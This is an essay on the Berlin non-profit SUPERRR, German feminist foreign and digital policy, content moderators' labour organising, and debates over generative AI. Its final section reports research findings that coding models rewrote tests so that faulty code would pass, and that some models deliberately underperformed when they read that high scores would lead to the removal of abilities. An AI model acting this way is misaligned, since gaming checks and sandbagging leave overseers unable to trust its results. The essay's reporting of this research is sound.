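On 1 March 2023 the Federal Foreign Office, then under the Green politician Annalena Baerbock, published its guidelines for feminist foreign policy, *Shaping Feminist Foreign Policy*. No formal input from SUPERRR is documented, although the ministry held well over 100 workshops and meetings from March 2022 onwards with experts from parliament, the administration, think tanks and civil society. In the summer of 2022 it also issued a call for papers. FriEnt's *Frauen-Power als Superkraft* reported that more than 40 experts responded and that the ministry published the texts of those who agreed. Kristina Lunz and Nina Bernarding of the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, which organised the 2022 summit, contributed a paper, *Beitrag zur Ausgestaltung einer deutschen Feministischen Außenpolitik*.

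SUPERRR's documented involvement consists of public argument at the 2022 side event and a workshop on AI and fundamental rights, which it ran at the Foreign Office's invitation in December 2023, nine months after the guidelines came out. It could also have attended a workshop or sent in a text that it did not want published.

The guidelines cover six fields of foreign policy: peace and security, humanitarian aid and crisis management, human rights, climate and energy, trade and investment, and culture. Digital policy is not a separate field, and the ministry put its main digital commitments under trade and investment, in the fifth guideline. It promised to work for international standards for "a fair and safe digital world" and for AI that is gender-equitable and free of discrimination "by design". It also wanted regulation to keep online spaces free of hate speech, and a fair share for women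 and marginalised groups in developing and regulating new technologies. The ministry was also drawing up guidelines for gender-equitable AI as chair of a task force in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

SUPERRR would support most of this, but the ministry's approach was narrower. "By design" implies that a system will be built, whereas SUPERRR also wants the option of refusing it. On supply chains, the ministry singled out textiles and agriculture, not the mining and ghost work that concern SUPERRR. The ministry also put the subject in a chapter on trade, which fits poorly with SUPERRR's view of it as social policy.

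The guidelines contained specific commitments, which feminist digital policy lacked. The Foreign Office aimed to spend 85 per cent of its project funding by 2025 on "gender-sensitive" projects, meaning those with equality as a significant aim, and a further 8 per cent on projects with equality as the main aim. It also promised to appoint an ambassador for feminist foreign policy. An official who ignored the policy would at least have had to explain the spending figures, whereas nobody had to answer for feminist digital policy. The need for that kind of accountability is probably the most useful lesson that Kloiber's side event could have drawn.

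### Another version of feminist digital policy

The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a think tank that advises parliament and the government, published Zilla and Reineke's study *Feminist Foreign and Development Policy in Practice* in 2024. In her chapter, Martha Stolze wrote that the government officially wanted a feminist approach but had not named any concrete measures in the Digital Strategy. She listed SUPERRR and two other German initiatives, HateAid and Netzforma*, among the groups demanding accessible software and protection from discrimination and violence online.

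Stolze focused mainly on the international digital strategy that the government adopted in February 2024. In her view, it established a feminist digital policy based on human rights more firmly across the ministries. But it had no specific measures against digital violence, such as rape threats, stalking and publishing someone's address, or against gendered disinformation, such as the false stories Russia has spread to discredit Ukrainian women. Both problems push women and queer people out of public debate.

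Stolze's argument about disinformation resembles Kloiber's about individual rights. A single false post about a female politician may be too mild to count as a crime, but thousands of them can drive her out of politics and discredit other women too. A court that judges each post separately will miss most of the harm. Stolze therefore wanted the law to treat the systematic disparagement of groups because of gendered traits as illegal content. Such a law would need a very careful definition of this content, since a prosecutor could otherwise use it against satire or harsh political criticism.

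Stolze and SUPERRR's contributors disagree about the state's role. Stolze wanted the state to make it easier to identify and prosecute perpetrators, and to persuade other countries to do the same. She acknowledged that this conflicts with protecting anonymity, but taking the victims' point of view, she gave priority to prosecution. The 2016 Feminist Principles of the Internet defended anonymity, and Chander's commentary for SUPERRR treats police technology as a source of harm. A minister who adopted "feminist digital policy" would still have to choose between helping the police find whoever sends a woman death threats and protecting the untraceable account of an activist hiding from a violent family.

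### Critics of feminist foreign policy

The Foreign Office's framework attracted far more criticism than SUPERRR's. One complaint was that the concept is vague. Claudia Zilla, who wrote the introduction to the SWP study, noted that governments with a feminist foreign policy rarely explain what they mean by feminism. A modest version would remove discrimination against women within one ministry's work, for instance by appointing more women as ambassadors (in Germany they led only 27 per cent of missions abroad). An ambitious version would involve asking whether the policies those ambassadors carry out are themselves unjust. The ministry had anticipated such criticism by calling its guidelines a "living document", open to criticism and correction, and the SWP study compares feminist foreign policy to democracy, which is also never finished. The comparison is fair up to a point, but democracies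 have constitutions and courts, and feminist foreign policy has no equivalent. The study concluded that one could not speak of a German feminist foreign policy until the whole cabinet had adopted a broader concept.

IMI, a German research group critical of the military, accused the ministry of militarising feminism and declaring arms deliveries feminist. The ministry had written that Russia's war against Ukraine showed that lives must sometimes be protected by military means, so feminist foreign policy was not the same as pacifism. IMI's accusation goes further than the text, because the ministry defended military protection without calling every arms delivery feminist. But the text leaves the ministry free to decide which deliveries qualify.

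Implementation was uneven. Amnesty International (2023) called the plan for gender budgeting a milestone and found that some embassies were already consulting feminist experts, but it asked for a more intersectional and anti-colonial approach. The journal article *Feministische Außenpolitik* noted that the government still had no plan for implementing its strategy on the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans and intersex people, although German advocacy groups had repeatedly called for one.

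Migration was the most obvious gap. Nadine Knapp and Anne Koch, also writing for the SWP, found that the Foreign Office mentioned it only in passing. The ministry could reply that immigration is mainly the interior ministry's responsibility. Knapp and Koch accepted this division of labour but thought it made cooperation more urgent, because foreign policy alone cannot protect a care worker from exploitation in a German household. The Foreign Office's list of ministries it wanted to work with named those for development, family affairs, the economy and defence, but covered the interior ministry only under "the other federal ministries".

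None of these critics was writing about SUPERRR, which had no documented part in the guidelines and no say in arms exports or asylum law. Their complaint about vagueness also applies to some of SUPERRR's principles, especially those that don't specify who must act. But unfinished ideas pose little risk to anyone when they come from a small non-profit rather than a ministry, whose staff would be left guessing what to do.

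### Wadephul drops the policy

Baerbock's successor, the Christian Democrat Johann Wadephul, announced in 2025 that Germany would depart from feminist foreign policy. The new coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had already left the concept out of its agreement. The coalition did keep the Women, Peace and Security agenda, which goes back to a 2000 United Nations Security Council resolution and calls for women to take an equal part in peace talks and reconstruction.

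In June 2025 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages could not yet tell what difference the announcement would make. The Foreign Office had pursued the policy largely through its spending, and parliament had not yet passed a budget for the year. The researchers thought officials might go on directing project money towards equality without using the word "feminist". They expected no radical change at the development ministry, which had its own feminist strategy and was still led by a Social Democrat.

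Niklas Balbon later interviewed 29 people from the Foreign Office, diplomacy, politics and civil society for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Feministische Außenpolitik weiterdenken*. He concluded that the policy had changed some emphases without transforming German foreign policy, and that much of the progress was fragile because it lacked political and institutional backing. He blamed low political priority, the lack of a plan for building the policy into everyday work, and a loss of credibility abroad. The foundation is close to the Greens, Baerbock's party, so it had no obvious political motive to criticise the policy.

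The digital commitments were in an even weaker position. The Digital Strategy ran only to 2025, and an agenda about peace talks does not obviously cover the promises on AI and online hate that the Foreign Office had listed under trade.

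## Data workers and generative AI, 2023 to 2026

One of the twelve principles is that companies should reveal their supply chains and end exploitation along them. From 2023, SUPERRR worked on this with content moderators, who review posts and videos all day and decide which ones a platform has to remove. Other kinds of data work include labelling pictures to train AI systems and rating chatbots' answers.

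### The moderators' manifesto

On 9 and 10 March 2023, about 50 moderators from different companies met in Berlin. Kloiber led the organising at SUPERRR, which held the meeting with the union ver.di, Aspiration and Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports tech workers in legal disputes. SUPERRR (2023) had announced it as the first gathering of moderators from across Germany. In *Putzkräfte der digitalen Plattformen*, Kloiber (2024) recalled that many of the moderators were young and had come from abroad to study or work. Some needed the job to keep their residence permits and felt that their employers used this to pressure them.

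The moderators wrote a manifesto with eight demands, which appears in full in Foxglove's *Social media content moderators in Germany launch manifesto for change* (2023). They wanted pay that reflects their skills, a hazard bonus of at least 35 per cent of salary, and access to an independent clinician at any hour. They also wanted companies to scrap their non-disclosure agreements and oppressive surveillance, and to encourage unions and works councils. The two most far-reaching demands were an end to all outsourcing, and equal pay and conditions for moderators everywhere. Equal pay would be fair, but it would also remove a company's main reason for hiring in Nairobi, where many moderators had moved because they could not find work at home.

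More than 300 moderators in Germany signed, 231 of them anonymously. One moderator later gave the Bundestag an estimate of at least 5,000 moderators. If that is right, about 6 per cent of the workforce signed.

### The 2023 hearing

On 14 June 2023, the day Foxglove published the manifesto, Kloiber and two moderators spoke to the Bundestag's digital committee. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 40. Sitzung* (2023), Kloiber called moderators the cleaners of our democracy and said they earned 14.40 euros an hour. She asked the committee to imagine judging a video from its first and last 15 seconds, 3,000 times a day. That number can't be literal, since the watching alone would take 25 hours. Her other figure, several hundred posts a day, is more plausible, and is still a lot when the posts include executions and child abuse.

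Cengiz Haksöz moderated Meta's content in Essen for Telus International, a contractor. He told the committee that he had spent 4,000 hours in five years on brutal material, and that the firm's "well-being" coaches were former moderators who reported to their bosses. At the end of a shift, his colleagues said "geçmiş olsun", Turkish for "get well soon", instead of goodbye. Daniel Motaung, who joined from South Africa, had moderated for Facebook's contractor Sama in Kenya and lost his job after he started organising his colleagues in 2019. In 2020, Meta had paid 52 million dollars to settle with American moderators over lasting damage to their mental health, as Coulter and Ersen reported for Reuters.

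Kloiber asked parliament for much less than the manifesto demanded of companies. She wanted the government to commission an empirical study of content moderation, and the digital committee to talk to the committees responsible for labour. She also wanted Germany to press for better working conditions through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Kloiber suggested that the European Commission write guidelines on how much training moderators need and what targets are reasonable.

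The argument for using this law is that exhausted moderators make worse decisions, so poor working conditions also put users at risk. Motaung said that he missed harmful posts when he was traumatised. Another advantage was that the law already existed. But the Act is mainly about users and society, so working conditions count only as far as they affect the results of moderation, and a platform might satisfy the Commission by buying better software and dismissing the moderators.

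Markus Reichel, a Christian Democrat, asked whether AI could do a first round of checking, since no amount of counselling makes a beheading less brutal. Kloiber called it wishful thinking that AI would take over the job. She said that AI barely worked for video, and that companies liked to talk about it to avoid talking about working conditions. She also thought full automation was undesirable, because opaque systems would judge satire and political comment, often in languages they had little training in. Her point about video concerned the technology of 2023 and is now dated, but her objection to leaving political speech to opaque software does not depend on how well the software works.

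### What followed for the workers

Telus suspended Haksöz after he testified. The company said he had not honoured his employment agreements, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ver.di called the suspension union busting, because Haksöz was running the election for a works council, the body that represents staff inside a German company. Fourteen members of the Bundestag signed a petition for him, but Telus then sought to dismiss him. By the time Kloiber wrote her 2024 article, he had won in the first court. His colleagues founded their works council, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers study their own industry.

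SUPERRR then extended the work to Kenya. In August 2024, moderators and other data workers from both countries met in Nairobi and drew up joint demands, which SUPERRR and the Kenyan organisation Siasa Place presented to policymakers in January 2025. *Data Work*, a review of that year by SUPERRR fellow Melake, also describes a workshop on whether supply-chain law can protect the people behind AI, and an assembly in Berlin where workers discussed founding a union and creating a vocational qualification. SUPERRR and the Data Workers' Inquiry raised money for former Sama workers, mostly migrant women, who were stranded in Nairobi without pay, and eleven of them got home.

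In 2025 TikTok dismissed about 150 content moderators in Berlin. They went on strike, the first strike at a social media platform in Germany, and ver.di and TikTok reached a settlement by the end of the year, but the moderators lost their jobs. Melake argued that TikTok was more likely to be shifting the work to cheaper contractors than automating it, and that talk of AI replacing workers "hides the truth". However, Zerr, Meiser and colleagues (2026), in *Arbeitsbedingungen und psychischer Gesundheitsschutz von Datenarbeiterinnen und Datenarbeitern*, report that TikTok moved the work both to outside contractors and to an AI system that the moderators themselves had trained. Melake is right that such systems still need people to correct them, but that does little for the Berlin moderators if TikTok needs fewer people or needs them elsewhere.

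Kloiber returned to the digital committee on 15 April 2026 for a hearing on data labelling. She said that non-disclosure agreements make the job a dead end because workers can't prove to another employer what they have done. She also objected that the world's richest companies invest in AI but leave essential work to contractors. Joan Kinyua, who chairs Kenya's Data Labelers Association, testified that she had earned about 250 dollars a month, often without a contract. Kinyua does not count on unions, according to an interview listed on netzpolitik.org's page *Data Labelers Association*. Kloiber, however, had told the committee in 2023 that unions were very important.

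The text is a set of 28 questions that Zerr and her colleagues in the Left party put to the government in July 2026. Among other things, they asked whether it would support EU guidelines on working conditions in content moderation and whether it planned an empirical study. Kloiber had requested both three years earlier. They also asked whether Germany's supply-chain law covers digital services, which Kloiber had said in 2024 she would look into. Her questions had evidently still not been answered.

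### Lindinger's case against generative AI

In September 2025 Elisa Lindinger published *AI and Unlikelihood*, a blog post explaining why SUPERRR largely does without generative AI. According to Orchestrate all the Things (2025), which interviewed her about the post, she had hoped to explain her position once and never have to discuss AI again. The post went viral on LinkedIn.

Lindinger argued in part that generative AI is extractive because it uses a lot of energy and water, depends on badly paid and invisible labour, and has involved massive breaches of copyright. She complained that companies excuse this damage by promising future benefits, such as a cure for cancer. SUPERRR had spent two years with the people who do the invisible labour.

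She also argued that the systems carry old injustices forward. A model learns from what people have written and photographed, which gives more weight to some languages and kinds of knowledge than to others. An organisation that fills its website with the model's output adds to the material the next model may learn from. Lindinger wrote that SUPERRR wanted "to be good ancestors", as quoted in HOLO's *Feminism Will Not Be Automated* (2025).

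Lindinger's third argument is that feminism includes work on oneself, and that "to outsource this work to AI is to shirk responsibility". In the interview, which HackerNoon reposted, she gave the example of translation. SUPERRR avoids certain terms, but language models put them back when translating its texts, and someone then has to remove them. Lindinger found this more work than hiring a translator who knows the craft.

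The argument about responsibility is the most convincing for an organisation whose main product is its words. It is weaker for a spreadsheet formula, which expresses nobody's values. The argument about extraction applies to both, but one small organisation's refusal saves very little electricity. SUPERRR seems to accept this. It wrote in *Bye Bye 2025* (2025) that it would normally have kept such a policy internal, but published it to set an example and show that there are alternatives to following the hype.

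The policy is also less strict than "opting out" suggests. Lindinger accepts AI for secondary functions, such as getting the gist of a foreign text. SUPERRR hires professionals for original research, art and published translations, and does not put its partners' data into applications when it cannot tell what happens to the data. A quick translation may well come from a generative model, so in practice SUPERRR has a strong presumption against use, with exceptions.

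### Feminists who use AI on conditions

Other feminists accept much of the same criticism but draw a different conclusion. Klein and D'Ignazio describe AI research as extractive and exclusionary, but offer principles for doing it better, partly so that people can spot predictable harms before a system is released. Gengler (2026) also critiques current systems and then proposes principles for feminist AI. Chayn, the survivor-led group whose exit buttons SUPERRR had cited as good practice, has discussed how to build and use AI with feminist values in a conversation hosted by One Future Collective.

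The best argument for conditional use is that refusing to use AI can also harm people. Suppose a women's helpline receives a message at night in a language that nobody on duty can read. SUPERRR's rule would allow a rough translation, provided the message stays confidential, but a machine-translated reply is harder to reconcile with leaving the organisation's own words to professionals. The helpline might reasonably decide that a clumsy reply now is better than a good one in the morning, or it might wait because a wrong word about where to meet could put the woman in danger. That decision depends on the case, and a general judgement about the AI industry doesn't settle it. Groups with little money also have the least choice, since many of the people SUPERRR wants to help, unlike SUPERRR itself, can't pay a translator.

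Stefan Kaufmann proposed a way to make such decisions in a 2025 lecture on public administration. RESET's *When Is GenAI Actually Useful?* reports that he drew four questions from the principle of proportionality, which lawyers use to judge whether the state may restrict someone's freedom. Under German law, a measure must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, be the mildest means that would work, and impose only a reasonable burden. Lindinger's favourite question about technology, "what for?", covers the first requirement. She would probably reject many uses under the third, because a translator, a search engine or no tool at all would do. Her disagreement with conditional users is therefore partly about facts, such as how good the tools are and what else a group can afford. They also disagree about whether using a product makes a group complicit in how a company made it, which better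 tools would not resolve.

### Myths in the library

In January 2026, SUPERRR and the Pankow public library began a series of evenings in Berlin called "AI: Power, Myths, Misconceptions". Kloiber, Lindinger and Katharina Mosene of netzforma* opened it. The programme for the second evening listed a discussion between Kloiber and the former TikTok employee Sonthaya Etschenberg about working conditions in the AI industry. About 50 people came to the third, which Kloiber facilitated and where two speakers gave three-minute talks. One of the speakers, Kloiber's colleague Zara Rahman, described the evening in *AI myths and AI slop* (2026), an issue of her newsletter Distillations/Constellations. She credited Kloiber with a format in which people felt comfortable enough to say what they thought. An older man said that the problems sounded like problems of society, so technology couldn't solve them.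 Rahman felt like cheering, though she admitted that people who go out on a freezing night to hear about AI myths are not a typical sample.

By the end, SUPERRR had held 14 sessions in libraries across the city. It collected what it had heard in a 22-page zine, SUPERRR's *Taking a Look at the most common AI myths* (2026), which treats eight beliefs as myths:

- there is one single thing called AI
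- its need for resources will soon stop being a problem
- it can tell us about the future
- it runs like a well-oiled machine
- it will take our jobs
- anyone who doesn't get on board will be left behind
- it will make us immortal
- it will become our overlord

The most useful point in SUPERRR's *AI Myths*, a post about the opening session, is that a language model and a program that reads scanned letters carry different risks, so people should name the method they mean. Its argument about the future, that a model trained on old data reproduces the past "by definition", is weaker, because weather models also learn from old measurements and forecast tomorrow's rain fairly well. The argument works better for decisions about people, where a forecast based on past discrimination can help to continue that discrimination.

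Kloiber's own public statements about AI's dangers mostly concern workers and public debate. She told the committee in 2023 that speculation about future AI does not change the conditions in which people work now. In May 2026, she again shared a stage with people who had done the work, two former data annotators from Kenya, in *Inside AI's Human Assembly Line* (Kloiber, Kinyua and Kanyugi, 2026). The more sweeping claims about generative AI come from Lindinger, Rahman and SUPERRR's unsigned texts.

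### Does AI stay hungry?

SUPERRR holds that large models are resource-intensive "and they will remain so", with only limited gains in efficiency. However, the price of getting a model to do a given task has fallen steeply in recent years. Prices reflect chip costs and profit margins as well as electricity, but a fall this steep is hard to explain without large gains in efficiency.

Total demand is still rising, and the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to grow strongly up to 2030. Demand can rise even as each task uses less electricity. If each task needs a tenth as much and people run twenty times as many tasks, consumption doubles.

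SUPERRR is therefore probably right that the problem won't go away soon, but wrong to suggest that the models can't become much more efficient. This matters for policy because more efficient models don't help if increased use cancels out the savings.

### Claude's constitution

At the third library evening, somebody asked about the "constitution" that Anthropic had published for its AI model Claude, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Rahman answered that publishing a constitution for a tech product was "a fantastic example of myth creation". In her view, it contributes to a story in which the product has rights and as much influence as a country. Most of her text also appears in *AI*, a post on SUPERRR's blog.

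The document has a technical use that her answer leaves out. Anthropic uses it in training, with the aim of shaping how Claude behaves.

The constitution is therefore more than publicity. That does not mean that Claude has rights, that the training reliably works, or that Anthropic needed such a grand name. The company could have trained on the same text and called it a manual, and Rahman's criticism of the name still stands. But publication lets outsiders compare what Claude does with what Anthropic said it should do, a benefit she did not mention.

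### Overlords and vacuum cleaners

Lindinger told her interviewer that talk of an AI overlord starts when people stop discussing particular applications and use "AI" as a placeholder. They then begin to imagine an all-powerful machine, she said, and it is "Terminator all the way down". SUPERRR's post on the opening session adds that AI "dreams, makes mistakes, deceives, and understands" about as much as a vacuum cleaner. This is a good joke about sloppy language, but it is out of date as a description of how current systems behave.

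Developers and researchers have documented coding models tampering with the tests that check their work. For example, a model asked to fix a program may rewrite the test so that the faulty program passes.

Sandbagging, or covert underperformance, is harder to explain with the vacuum cleaner comparison. To test for it, researchers have let models read that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of their abilities. Some models then scored worse than they could have.

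The reports show that a model can get round limits its developers have set and mislead them about how well it has worked. Both companies were able to find and study this behaviour, and neither report describes a system trying to rule anyone or settles whether a model understands anything. But a public office that used a model with this behaviour to check benefit claims could get worse results on some kinds of case without knowing it. That risk falls between the zine's well-oiled machine and its overlord, and it gives SUPERRR a further reason to demand evaluation and a veto.
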